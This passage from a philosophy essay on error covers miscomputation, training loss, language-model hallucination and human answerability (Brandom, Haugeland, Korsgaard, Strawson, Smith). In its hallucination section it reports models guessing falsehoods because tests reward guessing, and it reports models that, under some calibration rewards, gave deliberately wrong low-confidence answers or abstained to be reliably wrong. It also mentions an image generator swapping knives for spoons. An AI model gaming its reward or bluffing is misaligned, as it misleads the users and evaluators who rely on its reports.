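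Design errors cannot be miscomputations, because the machine does what its structure and program determine. The fault lies with a designer, manufacturer, programmer or user. A machine that catches fire or loses power does not miscompute either, since it has stopped computing. The difficult case is a machine that is damaged but still produces outputs.

Dewhurst's example is an AND gate, a component that should give a high output only when both of its inputs are high. The gate responds to the sum of the two voltages and switches on when the sum passes a threshold. If a high input is one volt and a low input is zero, a threshold of 1.5 volts makes it an AND gate. If the component deteriorates and the threshold falls to 0.5 volts, one high input is enough, so the gate computes OR. It now gives a high output when only one input is high, where its designer wanted a low one, and this could make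 a calculator give a wrong answer. Dewhurst agrees that the gate has malfunctioned, but he denies that it has computed AND wrongly, because its structure now embodies the rule for OR, and it computes OR correctly.

One could reply that the gate was supposed to compute AND, so we may as well call its new behaviour a miscomputation. Dewhurst thinks this is harmless as loose talk but misleading about what computation is. He argues that the gate has no access to its designer's intentions and that we cannot blame it for following the "wrong" rule. This is true, but we can call the output wrong without blaming the gate, just as we can say that a heart has failed without supposing that it knew its function.

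Dewhurst also discusses the philosopher Chris Tucker, who distinguishes what a mechanism is supposed to do from what it actually does and defines miscomputation as a mismatch between the two. Dewhurst is willing to accept that such mismatches explain what people usually call miscomputation, but he wants to reserve the word "computation" for what the mechanism actually does. To this extent they disagree about a word, since both can say that the gate gives a high output where its design requires a low one.

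Other philosophers hold that a system computes only if its states represent something. Dewhurst concedes that, on their view, a machine might miscompute when a fault makes a state misrepresent the machine's surroundings and the machine then gives an erroneous output. He rejects that view of computation, but his argument does not affect Turing's errors of conclusion, because they depend on what an output means rather than on which rule the circuit follows.

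Piccinini thinks that a good theory of computation must explain miscomputation, partly because computer scientists work hard to avoid it. Dewhurst answers that they are avoiding several different things. A programming error is fixed by changing the instructions and a worn gate by replacing it, so using one name for both may obscure which repair is needed. He adds that a computer virus causes a malfunction from the computer owner's point of view but works perfectly from the virus author's, much as an unusual designer might want Kripke's gear to slip.

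Dewhurst's position has a difficulty that these replies do not remove. If a gate's rule is whatever its present structure makes it do, then the gate cannot depart from its rule, and "computes correctly" adds nothing to a description of its behaviour. Suppose a gate behaves as an AND gate when cool and as an OR gate when warm. Saying that it correctly computes a complicated function of its inputs and its temperature would only be a way to avoid admitting that it sometimes gets AND wrong. Kripke would also question whether a finite structure can embody one rule and no other, a problem Dewhurst acknowledges only in a footnote.

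### Training error

The programmer who wrote x + y at least had a specification that called for x × y. Trained models, such as image classifiers and language models, have no line-by-line specification like this. Their behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, sometimes many billions of them, which a training procedure sets using examples. Buda and colleagues therefore argue that we should judge a model together with its training data and the procedure that produced it, because its function emerges from that process.

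People write the training procedure and choose the data, so both can contain ordinary design errors, such as an unsuitable setting or badly collected examples. The finished model's response to a new input is less predictable. Buda and colleagues say that a prediction error occurs whenever the model's label differs from the true one. They regard such errors as inevitable because a model learns only an approximation from a limited number of examples, and because unmeasured factors also affect the right answer. In one well-known experiment, imperceptible changes to a picture of a panda caused an otherwise accurate classifier to label it a gibbon with high confidence.

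During training, however, "error" usually means a number to be reduced. Many classifiers give each possible label a probability, and the cross-entropy loss for an example is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the right label and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a classifier sees a photograph of a fox and gives "fox" a probability of 0.1 and "dog" 0.6. The loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over many examples. If the classifier later gives "fox" 0.3 and "dog" 0.5, the loss for this photograph falls to about 1.20.

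The error in this sense has almost halved, but the classifier still labels the fox a dog, so the number of correct labels would not change. If the classifier later gives "fox" a probability of 0.9, the label is right but the loss is still about 0.11. Language models have a loss even when they predict text well, because many words could follow "The bookkeeper opened the" and a good model spreads its probability over them. A positive loss does not show that anyone or anything has made a mistake. Turing gave a similar warning when he proposed training machines with signals he called punishments and rewards, saying that his definitions did not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine.

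### Four standards for one output

We can judge a model's output by its training objective, by the label in a test, by what the user wants, or by the facts. These standards often agree, so it is easy to forget that they are different.

Suppose someone asks a language model to complete the sentence "People use only ... of their brains," and it supplies "ten per cent". If the training text often repeats this myth, the answer has a low loss, so it is good by the training objective even though it is false. It might count as right or wrong on a test, depending on whether the person who wrote the answer key believed the myth. And it may be what the user wants, if she is a novelist writing lines for a misinformed character.

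A test can also mark a correct answer wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that this may happen when the test requires an exact match and the key does not list the answer's wording. For example, a model that gives a city's older name could lose the point without having said anything false.

Buda and colleagues describe a face recognition system that labels a man with feminine features as female. If its function is to sort faces by typically male and female features, it has functioned correctly, even though the label is false. If it labels him male, the label is true, but the training data hardly justify it. They conclude that a model can function correctly and still give incorrect outputs, or malfunction and still give correct ones.

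The user's and the developer's purposes may also conflict. In repeated tests between August 2024 and May 2025, Buda and colleagues asked Microsoft's Bing Image Creator for "A person holding a knife" and got cartoon figures, one of them a tomato, with wooden spoons. They attribute this to automatic measures against violent or biased images. When they added "in the kitchen" to the prompt, they got realistic people with knives. The spoons may have suited a developer who wanted to avoid violent pictures, but the user had asked for a knife.

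An output can satisfy all four standards and still be open to criticism. Buda and colleagues cite a classifier that learned to tell wolves from dogs partly by the background, because the wolves in its training pictures often stood in snow. They say it makes an error of justification when it correctly labels a wolf in the snow. The bookkeeper who guesses 125 also reaches the right total by a bad method. We can criticise her for guessing, but we would correct the classifier by giving it better training pictures.

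### Why language models produce false statements

Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

They trace such answers partly to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate the distribution of a large body of text. Even if the text contained no errors, they argue, the model would generate some. Their proof connects generating statements with the easier task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Imagine a mixture of statements, half of them valid ones from the training distribution and half random errors. We can use a language model to sort them by counting a statement as valid if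 the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues then show that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of the mixture that it misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration and is usually small after pretraining.

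Birthdays illustrate the formula. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, no pattern in the other birthdays will reveal it, and the model can sort correct statements about it from incorrect ones no better than chance. That makes err_iiv about one half. Each correct birthday has 364 incorrect alternatives, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Doubling err_iiv gives about one, so nearly every date the model generates for such people will be wrong. A related result is that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of them. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would fail to imitate the training text.

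Developers then train the model further, often to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after this stage because most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has a 20 per cent chance of being right, giving it scores 0.2 on average, whereas abstaining scores 0. Students bluff in exams for the same reason. If a wrong answer lost a point, the average would be 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, and abstaining would be better. With that penalty, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above one half.

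Kalai and colleagues compare two models that are identical except that one expresses uncertainty and the other always guesses. The model that guesses scores higher on tests that mark answers only as right or wrong, even though it produces more falsehoods. They therefore want the main tests to stop penalising "I don't know", since adding a few hallucination tests would not outweigh the rest. The word "guesses" here describes the model's answers and their chances of being right, and leaves open whether the model makes claims that it could defend.

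If developers keep the models that score best, and guessing improves scores, then a model that gives a false birthday may be doing just what its developers selected it to do. On an etiological account of function, the model would be misrepresenting the date without malfunctioning. The developers presumably also wanted true answers, so they made an error of their own when they chose a test that rewards guessing.

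Later papers support parts of this explanation. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports, as an established finding, that the rarer a concept was in the pretraining text, the more likely models are to fabricate information about it. It also tests models on nonexistent concepts and finds that the models behave much as they do with rare ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human ratings, as well as tests, can encourage fabrication. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hesitant ones, so a model trained on their preferences will receive more reward for a plausible fabrication than for admitting ignorance.

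Models can also give false answers confidently rather than as guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that models reproduce familiar human misconceptions, and a model could state the myth about brains with high confidence. *CalibraRL* (2026), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, found many wrong answers with a confidence above 0.8. A one-point penalty would not discourage these, because answering at a confidence of 0.8 still has an expected score of 0.6 by the model's own estimate. The penalty helps only if that estimate is roughly right. *CalibraRL* also observes that a reward for correctness alone gives hesitant and confident errors the same score.

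Training models to abstain has had some success. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a moderate reward for saying "I don't know". Wrong answers fell significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

A model can also say "I don't know" because doing so earns reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) examined rewards that depend on how well a model's stated confidence matches its correctness. Under some of them, a model does better by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong, with very low confidence, than by trying to answer correctly. The graders counted abstentions as wrong answers. As the models' accuracy fell, they generally abstained more, and the paper concludes that abstaining was mostly a way to be reliably wrong.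 A logarithmic reward designed to remove this advantage did not produce the effect.

Even a well-designed penalty sets a level of acceptable risk. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) objects that earlier methods build a single level into the model, although users differ. Someone playing a quiz may welcome an answer that is 70 per cent likely to be right, but a nurse checking a dose should not get one without a warning. An earlier method let the user state a confidence target in the prompt, but its developers reported that the model did not learn to adjust its behaviour to the target. The 2026 paper proposes a way to train models that do. Such a model should give an answer that is 70 per cent likely to be right if the target is 50 per cent, but abstain if the target is 90 per cent, even if the answer would have been true.

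## What an agent stands to lose by being wrong

Penalizing a model in training for giving a false birthday changes what it is likely to answer later, but it does not follow that the model has lost anything. A bookkeeper who keeps sending out wrong totals does seem to lose something, even if nobody cuts her fee. According to the philosopher Robert Brandom, she loses the right to have others rely on what she says. John Haugeland thought that people who try to get things right risk having to give up their whole way of understanding a subject. Christine Korsgaard holds that someone who acts badly becomes less of a unified agent. Machines also lose people's trust when they get things wrong, so these accounts need to explain how the bookkeeper's loss is different.

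### The copper wire

Brandom (2018) describes making a claim as using one's authority to make oneself responsible. The speaker takes on a commitment that she must be ready to defend, and her entitlement to it is always open to question. In one of his examples, reported in *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025), anyone who claims that an object is made entirely of copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made entirely of aluminium.

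A person can break these rules. No object can be all copper and all aluminium, but a confused person can claim that one is both. Brandom (2020), in *Précis of A Spirit of Trust*, points out that someone can likewise be committed to a creature's being a rodent and to its being a reptile, but cannot be entitled to both commitments. And someone who calls an animal a reptile is committed to its being a vertebrate, even if he denies it.

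Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer that a wire is copper. The customer keeps track of what she must now defend and what she has a right to claim, which Brandom calls "deontic scorekeeping". His ledger might look like this:

| Stage | What she must defend | What she has a right to claim | What about "It is aluminium"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a challenge | It is copper; it conducts electricity | Both, by default | Her claim rules it out |
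| After a failed defence | Both, as before | Neither, on the grounds she gave | Her claim still rules it out |
| After a retraction | Neither | Neither, unless she finds new grounds | No longer ruled out, but she needs evidence to claim it |

She does not have to prove her claim at the start, because on Brandom's account a claim can stand until someone has reason to question it. Then the customer remarks that the wire is silvery. She answers by pointing to the label, but it turns out to belong to another reel. Having said that the wire is copper, she now has to defend a claim that she cannot defend. Retracting it releases her from that obligation but does not entitle her to say that the wire is aluminium. She can still show that the wire conducts electricity by testing it with a meter.

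An agent's error may also affect what other people can justifiably claim. If the customer has told his builder that the wire is copper, solely on the assistant's word, he now has to find other support for the claim or withdraw it himself.

Suppose the assistant then scrapes the wire and finds copper under a thin coating of tin. She should be entitled to claim again that it is copper. Schaefer (2016) argues that the inferential relations at the centre of Brandom's theory make it impossible to recover a lost entitlement, so the theory needs modifying. If this is right, the ledger describes how people lose entitlements better than how they regain them.

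According to Brandom, a person who discovers that two of her commitments conflict has to refine them or give one up. In his reading of the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, she must also reconstruct her earlier claims as steps towards a better understanding. Brandom describes this as confessing one's failures and trusting others to forgive them. Forgiving them takes work because it means finding what was right in the failed attempt. For example, the chemist Antoine Lavoisier thought that all acids contain oxygen. Later chemists could say that he was right to look for a common constituent but wrong about which one it was.

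### Losing the right to be believed

If the assistant fails once to defend a claim, she loses only that claim and whatever depended on it. If she fails every week, customers stop taking her word for things. They ask for proof even when she has excellent reasons for what she says, and eventually they take their questions to someone else.

Brandom explains this kind of standing by mutual recognition. In an example that Sparrow and Flenady repeat, someone considers himself a good chess player. Whether he has that status depends on the people he regards as good at chess, and if they do not treat him as good, he ought to reconsider. Sparrow and Flenady add that people who make bad claims may feel ashamed, be excluded from later discussions of the matter, or be formally punished for professional malpractice.

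In the fable, the boy who falsely cried wolf eventually sees a real one. He now has excellent evidence and is entitled to the claim, but he has lost the standing to pass it on because the villagers no longer take his word. People can lose this standing without deserving to, as when villagers ignore an honest boy because he is a stranger.

Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, doubts that Brandom's notion of commitment is normative at all, and denies that commitment and entitlement resemble obligation and permission in the way Brandom claims. The person who calls the wire both copper and aluminium shows why one might have such doubts. He has both commitments but no obligation to keep saying both things, and if anything he ought to stop saying one of them. Brandom's remarks about repair suggest the reply that the commitments are normative because having both obliges him to change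 something.

*Brandom's Challenges* also questions whether the scorekeeper and the speaker really address each other. It notes that Brandom calls their relation "I–Thou" and writes of challenging particular people and deferring to them, but that he uses the label mainly to reject theories on which a speaker relates to a whole community. This matters for the comparison with machines because if the customer could keep his ledger without ever asking the assistant anything, he could perhaps keep one for a thermometer too.

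### Impossible results

Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". He later explained more fully what giving a damn involves, using science as his main example.

In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview, Haugeland and Pagondiotis discuss how scientists put their claims at risk. A theory rules out some conceivable experimental results, so a careful experiment can produce a result that conflicts with it. Haugeland says that someone who did not care about such conflicts could not be a scientist. He calls this caring "ordinary" responsibility and thinks it drives most research. But some conflicts remain after great effort, and scientists then need a deeper responsibility, which involves facing the possibility that they must give up the whole theory.

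Haugeland calls the attitude behind this existential commitment. A person with this commitment insists that her understanding of the world make sense of what she encounters, so she is prepared to change or abandon that understanding if it cannot.

The history of astronomy contains examples of all the responses he has in mind. When Uranus departed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier explained this by the pull of an unknown planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. Mercury's orbit did not fit the theory either, and Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, but there was none. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested revising Newton's law so that gravity weakened with distance very slightly faster than Newton had thought. Albert Einstein accounted for the orbit in 1915 with general relativity, which abandoned Newton's understanding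 of gravity as a force.

An astronomer who had worked with Newton's theory all her life stood to lose more than one correct prediction if the theory was wrong. The theory had shaped which questions she thought worth asking and what she counted as an answer. Haugeland describes taking responsibility in general as "standing up and deciding who one is", which seems to fit her position.

Most errors put nothing like this at risk. When the bookkeeper's columns fail to balance, she looks for a slip and never considers giving up arithmetic. But she does refuse to ignore the discrepancy, and someone who ignored it would hardly be keeping books. Haugeland claims only that at least some people must sometimes be capable of the deeper responsibility if anything is to be about the world in its own right, rather than getting its meaning from something else, as a diagram does from its users. His reason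 is that the idea of being right about things would be empty unless one could also be wrong about them, in a way that depended on the things themselves.

Haugeland regarded existential commitment as fundamentally an individual matter. In *Giving a Damn* (2016), a collection of essays on Haugeland's work, Bennett Helm objects that this fails to make sense of the public world that scientists share. Helm thinks that people make the commitment jointly, to one another as well as to the world. He analyses it through emotions such as resentment, gratitude, guilt and trust, which people direct at each other in connected patterns. On his view, an individual can take responsibility for how she understands the world only because others can hold her responsible for it.

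If an astronomer hides a measurement that contradicts her theory, Haugeland can say that she has failed to keep her own commitment. Helm can also explain why her colleagues feel betrayed. Helm's view seems to fit less well when a scientist abandons a theory that all her colleagues still accept, since they aren't pressing her to abandon it and may resent her for doing so. He could reply that she and her colleagues share a commitment to making sense of the results but disagree about what it requires.

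### Defective action

Korsgaard argues that some standards follow from what a thing is. A house is a shelter, so one that lets in the rain is a bad house, whatever anyone thinks of its appearance. In her 2009 book *Self-Constitution*, she applies this idea to actions. An action, unlike a sneeze, comes from the person as a whole, and people make themselves into unified agents by choosing what to do. An action that unifies the person badly is defective as an action, just as the leaking house is defective as a house.

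One of her examples is a student called Jeremy, who sits down to study for an exam but feels restless and goes for a walk. He passes a bookshop and goes in to look at a book. Before he finds it, a friend invites him to a bar. The noise there gives him a headache, so he goes home without having a drink, in too much pain to study. He has dropped each plan for the next impulse, and by the end of the evening he has done almost nothing he set out to do.

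Korsgaard can explain a kind of loss that does not depend on other people's trust, since Jeremy has lost something even if nobody ever hears about his evening. Her account fits the bookkeeper's 115 less well, because dropping a digit does not put the bookkeeper in conflict with herself. The bookkeeper would be more like Jeremy if she had decided to check the column and kept finding other things to do.

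The philosopher David Enoch objected in 2006 that someone might not care about being an agent. This person, whom Enoch calls a "shmagent", could agree that his behaviour is defective as action and ask why that should matter to him. Defenders of views like Korsgaard's often reply that only agents ask for reasons. At most, this shows that he cannot escape the standard, and he might still fall short of it without minding.

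### The error condition

Korsgaard has also written that "there is no normativity if you cannot go wrong". Philosophers call a more precise form of this idea the error condition. Fix writes in *The Error Condition* that a principle is normative for an agent's action only if the agent can err with respect to it. If fruit fell faster than our formulation of the law of gravity allows, the formulation would be false, but a driver who keeps to the left on Route 66 does not falsify American traffic law.

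Douglas Lavin argued in 2004 that this condition causes difficulties for philosophers like Korsgaard, who derive the standards of action from what agency is. They say the ability to act is partly the ability to follow certain principles. If it is also partly the ability to violate them, agency seems to give us no reason to follow them rather than violate them.

Fix considers two possibilities. In the first, an agent has one capacity to comply with principles and another to deviate from them. She would need a further principle to decide which to use, but she could comply with or deviate from that one too. In effect, her instructions would be "do A or do not do A", so nothing she did could violate them. In the second, a single capacity to act includes both complying and deviating. Its instruction would be "do A and do not do A", which nobody can follow.

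Lavin responds by weakening the condition. On the strongest reading he considers, an agent falls under a principle only if she could make a basic practical error with respect to it, such as turning left on the order "right turn" although she heard the order and knows left from right. On a weaker reading, she need only be able to act in error because of faulty thinking about the facts. Lavin rejects the strong reading for one he calls logical, which requires only that some kind of action would violate the principle, whether or not this agent could perform it. One of his reasons is that norms should also apply to a perfectly rational agent, for whom acting correctly would be no accident.

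Fix thinks all these readings are wrong to treat error as a further thing that someone can do. In his view, to err is to do imperfectly what one has a capacity to do. Anyone who can walk can trip, and a goldfish can do neither, but nobody learns to trip as a separate skill. The bookkeeper's 115 is therefore an imperfect exercise of her capacity to add. That capacity also sets the standard for her answer, so given 36 and 18, someone adding should get 54, while someone dividing should get 2.

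Some of these imperfections express a defect in how well a person has developed the capacity, as when a walker takes a false step. Others come from outside, as when Fix's master builder of sandcastles builds further up the beach than the water has ever reached, and an undiscovered underwater volcano sends a wave over the castle. The builder fails, but his skill was not at fault. Even a perfectly rational human being could fail like this, so Fix keeps a version of the strong reading, on which a principle is normative for my action only if a basic practical error can happen in my action, though I need no capacity for making one.

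If Fix is right, failure does not always threaten the agent who fails. The sandcastle builder loses his castle but is as capable an agent as before. The loss of unity that Korsgaard describes could then follow only from errors that reveal something wrong with the agent, and perhaps only from some of those.

The error condition does not by itself distinguish the bookkeeper from a calculator. It is necessary for a norm but not sufficient, and a calculator can also show a wrong sum. Fix distinguishes them by holding that only organisms have capacities. Rocks and other lifeless things have only what he calls vulnerabilities, such as the possibility that a bomb will blow them up, and nothing explodes well or badly. Calculators, however, do add well or badly by the standards of the people who design and use them. Fix could answer that those standards do not come from the calculator's nature. But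 his test for a capacity is whether an organism can do something well or badly, so it excludes machines from the start.

### Ratings and rights

A bookkeeper who makes mistakes can lose her clients' trust, but machines can lose people's trust too. A hospital stops using a thermometer that gives wrong readings, and a company withdraws a translation program after users give it one star. We need some reason to think that the bookkeeper's loss is different in kind from the thermometer's.

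Brandom gives the example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" reliably in front of red things. As Sparrow and Flenady explain, we can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because squawks and red things go together, as do a photocell's response and certain frequencies of light. When a person says that something is red, we can also use what she says as a premise and hold her to its consequences, such as that the thing has a colour and is not green.

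A reliability score measures how well reports match the facts. Suppose a parrot and a human lookout have each been right in 95 of their last 100 reports, and then each is right in only 60 of the next 100. Their scores have fallen equally, and we should rely less on both. But the lookout can contest the count. She may point out that she had warned of fog hiding the view in some of the 40 wrong cases, and she may retract other reports. Retracting a report ends her commitment to it, but the report still counts as wrong in her accuracy score.

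A source can be informative without having any right to our belief. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is never correct, but a nurse who knows this can subtract two and get the right temperature every time. If a bookkeeper secretly adds ten to every bill, a client who has found her out can likewise subtract ten and learn exactly what he owes. But he is now treating her as the nurse treats the thermometer. He no longer takes her word for what he owes, and his willingness to do so is a large part of what she has lost. By contrast, we usually take a stranger's word for directions, although we know nothing about her record.

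An entitlement differs from a rating because it depends partly on what the speaker owes. A sceptic could reply that it is only a more elaborate rating, since listeners pay attention to explanations and retractions because people who offer them honestly are more likely to be right next time. That may well be one of their reasons, but a rating does not include the speaker's obligations. After a failed defence, the shop assistant ought to withdraw her claim, and the customer can complain if she does not, whereas the nurse is responsible for doing something about a faulty thermometer.

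An agent can also suffer injustice. People who disbelieve an honest witness because of her accent wrong her, but an unfairly low rating for a thermometer wrongs its manufacturer, if anyone. Sparrow and Flenady similarly argue that we can hold something morally responsible only if we could imagine feeling remorse for having done so unjustly, and they doubt that we could feel this towards a machine. They acknowledge that the details of their argument are controversial.

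Machines can lose more than a score, though. A car that fails its safety inspection may lose its certificate, much as a driver may lose her licence. Both losses are normative, because they change what people are allowed to do. The driver must then stay off the road herself, but the duty not to drive an unsafe car falls on its owner and anyone who might borrow it.

A harder form of the objection to Haugeland's account is that a machine could copy what his scientist does. A navigation program might detect that two sensors disagree, discount the faulty one and, if the conflict continued, revise its map or build a new one. Haugeland would answer that the program only does what its programmers told it to. He says that a computer cannot refuse to run its highest-priority program, whereas people can choose whether to follow the rules that others give them. Someone might suggest that a person who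 refuses on grounds of conscience is also just following a higher-priority rule. Haugeland calls this suggestion "absurd, and even vile", but that does not explain why it is false.

A better reply for Helm would be that nothing in the example suggests that the program cares about the map it discards, while the astronomer who gives up Newton's theory gives up something she has lived by. But then the difference depends on caring, and we could not tell from the program's success in resolving conflicts whether it cared. Helm could add that the astronomer's colleagues share a commitment with her. People swear at printers, but few seriously believe that the printer has betrayed them.

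The loss of unity that Korsgaard describes also has a counterpart in machines. If the heating and the air conditioning in an office run against each other all day, they hardly work as one system. An animal whose heart is failing loses its unity more literally, because the heart helps to maintain all the animal's other parts. The office and the animal did not choose the principles that hold them together, but Korsgaard thinks that people do choose theirs, so the unity Jeremy undoes is partly his own work.

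It is less clear that a person must be worse off for being wrong. Imagine a swindler who moves to a new town whenever people stop believing him, and who never thinks about the old ones. By Brandom's standard he has lost his entitlements in every town he has left and owes each of them a retraction, even if he is perfectly comfortable. A bird that eats a poisonous butterfly, by contrast, is worse off but owes nobody anything. Haugeland's scientist must care about the conflict between theory and result, or she would not be at risk in the way he describes. Jeremy's evening falls apart whether or not he minds, though it is still his evening.

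## Justification, excuse and criticism after an error

When the client finds 115 in the ledger, he does not know whether the bookkeeper added badly, misread a figure or had a good reason for the entry. The natural way to find out is to ask her, and her answer affects what each of them should do next.

### The client's question

The client challenges the figure: "The two invoices were for 68 and 57, so why does it say 115?" He gives his reason for doubting it, so she knows what her reply must address. She can justify the entry, excuse it, or admit the fault and correct it. Someone may also claim that she is exempt from such questions.

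| Kind of reply | Sample | What the client should check | What follows if the reply is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | "He paid ten in advance, so 115 is what he still owes." | Whether the payment arrived | The client withdraws the challenge |
| Excuse | "The 57 was handwritten, and I read it as 47." | Whether a careful person could have misread it | She corrects the entry, and he does not blame her |
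| Exemption | A colleague says, "She was delirious with fever that day." | Whether she really was that ill when she made the entry | Nobody asks for her reasons, and someone corrects the entry |
| Admission with correction | "I forgot to carry the one. It should be 125, and I've sent a new bill." | Whether the new figure is right | She may owe an apology, and he decides whether to blame her |

If the customer did pay ten in advance, the entry was right and the client was mistaken, though reasonably so if nobody had told him about the payment. But suppose the client checks and finds that the ten came from another customer with the same surname. The bookkeeper can no longer say that 115 was correct, but she can point out that the bank statement gave only a surname. If the surname was good evidence, she has justified making the entry, although the entry is false. If she should also have looked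 at the account number, she has at best an excuse.

The client may also reject the excuse about the handwriting. For example, if a typed copy of the invoice was on her desk, she did not have to rely on the handwritten one.

Someone else usually claims an exemption on a person's behalf, because a person who can competently explain why nobody should ask her for reasons is already giving some. But a bookkeeper who made an error while she had a fever can claim an exemption for that day herself once she has recovered.

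Her admission is not a defence, but it may still limit her loss of entitlement, since the client now has a figure she is prepared to stand by.

### Reasoning with people and managing them

The difference between excuses and exemptions goes back to the British philosopher P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. Strawson noticed that people have two ways of persuading us not to resent someone who has hurt us. They may offer an excuse, such as "He didn't know" or "He didn't mean to", as a reason to see this injury differently, though we could still resent him for another. Or they may offer an exemption, such as "He's only a child" or "He wasn't himself", as a reason to suspend our usual attitudes towards him, in general or for a while.

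Those usual attitudes include resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings. Strawson called them participant attitudes, because we have them towards people we are involved with. He contrasted them with the objective attitude, in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat, cure or train. He thought that if our attitude to someone is wholly objective, we can talk and even negotiate with him, but only pretend to reason with him.

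We sometimes take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults too, as a matter of policy, out of curiosity or for relief from the strain of dealing with them. If the client notices that the bookkeeper's errors cluster at the end of the month and quietly rechecks those pages, he is managing her. This may be prudent, but it gives her no chance to tell him that he always hands her the worst invoices at that time. Strawson says that parents have to combine the two attitudes, and perhaps the teacher who asks a pupil how he got 115 does too.

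Strawson was mainly interested in good and ill will, and a wrong total usually shows neither. Amaya points out that "I did not mean to do that" may show that someone bore no ill will without fully excusing them, because people can be to blame without ill will. Smith, in *Deep Responsibility*, extends answerability beyond morality, so the client can question the total of 115 as arithmetic without resentment.

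### Causes and grounds

An engineer who wants to know why a calculator wrongly showed 115 might try other sums, swap in a working display and open the case. She has finished when she can say which part to replace. If a person gave that figure, a critic would ask what the person took to support it. Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, says that to answer for something is to give reasons that "at least purport to justify it". A worn contact can cause the wrong figure, but it is not a reason of that kind.

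People's errors also have causes, and an investigator could study the bookkeeper much as the engineer studies the calculator. He might find that she drops digits after lunch or under a flickering lamp. These findings could be more useful than her own account for preventing the next error, but the client could not learn from them whether there was any justification for the figure 115.

The philosopher John McDowell drew a related distinction in *Mind and World* (1994). He was criticising the idea that experience supports our beliefs just by acting on us from outside, before we have understood it. If experience worked that way, nobody could blame us for the resulting beliefs, but nothing would justify them. The idea offers, in McDowell's phrase, "exculpations where we wanted justifications". He gave the example of a person who has been banished from a place and is then dropped there by a tornado.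 She is not to blame for being there, but the ban still applies.

McDowell's exculpation is stronger than an excuse, because the banished person did nothing that needs excusing. The same would be true of the bookkeeper if a sneeze had jerked her pen and turned 125 into 115. But if she says "I read it as 47", she gives both a cause and a ground for the entry. The misreading led to the entry, and what she thought she saw would have supported it, since 68 + 47 is 115. The client can correct the misreading by showing her the invoice again.

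People can be wrong about their own reasons. Smith discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's argument that people often reach moral judgements by quick intuition and make up justifications afterwards. She thinks this doesn't refute her view, because an intuition may itself embody a judgement about reasons. If the bookkeeper thinks of a justification only when the client asks, it is poor evidence of why she wrote 115, but it may still show that 115 is right. If the customer did pay ten in advance, the accounts are correct even if the bookkeeper had forgotten the payment and got to 115 by dropping a digit, though the client would still have reason to worry about her adding.

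### What we can ask people to answer for

Philosophers disagree about what people can answer for, and why. Smith thinks people can answer for something only if it reflects their own judgement of reasons, though it need not be deliberate. Meyer (2016), in *Flavors of Responsibility*, retells Smith's example of forgetting a close friend's birthday. Smith didn't choose to forget, but we hold ourselves and others responsible for such lapses. Smith thinks these lapses can reflect what we consider important, so we may have to answer for beliefs, fears and failures to notice as well as for actions.

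Shoemaker agrees that answerability requires a connection with judgement, but he thinks some kinds of responsibility do not. In one of his examples, the mother of a serial killer judges her son to be worthless and still cannot stop caring about him. Her caring shows something about her, so it is attributable to her, but he thinks she has no justification to give for it. Smith replies that the mother may well have reasons in their shared history, since a woman who gave the child up at birth would presumably not feel the same. Meyer also questions Shoemaker's assumption that "he is my son" is not reason enough for attachment. Smith admits that such examples will not settle the disagreement.

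Smith has a better argument from obsessive-compulsive disorder. The disorder explains much of what a person with it does and feels, so by Shoemaker's test she seems to be responsible for it. But suppose we call a man a disloyal friend for not visiting someone in hospital and then learn that he has a severe form of the disorder. We take the criticism back. Smith concludes that even criticism of someone's character presupposes that he can answer for what we are criticising. She acknowledges that the disorder also raises a difficulty for her own view. A fear of contamination looks very much like a judgement that something is dangerous, so she has to explain why the man is not answerable for that fear.

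Shoemaker later matched each kind of responsibility with something we evaluate. Attributability concerns an agent's character, answerability concerns judgement, and accountability concerns regard for others, according to a review of his 2015 book *Responsibility from the Margins* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A dropped digit may reveal nothing about any of these.

### Answering to standards

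In *Answerability Without Reasons*, O'Brien (2021) argues that we are answerable for our intentional actions in a more basic way that does not depend on our reasons. This answerability is not limited to moral matters. For example, a person may have to defend a poor method of removing glue.

She separates reasons from what she calls practical standards. A reason counts for or against doing something, and a person can weigh it against other reasons. Practical standards are requirements a person must meet to do what they have already decided to do. To make tea, a person has to put water in the kettle, switch it on and pour boiling water on the leaves. They do not weigh these steps against each other, and none of the steps is an argument for having tea. Someone who tells them that the water isn't boiling yet is criticising how they are making tea, and may have no opinion about whether they should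 be making it.

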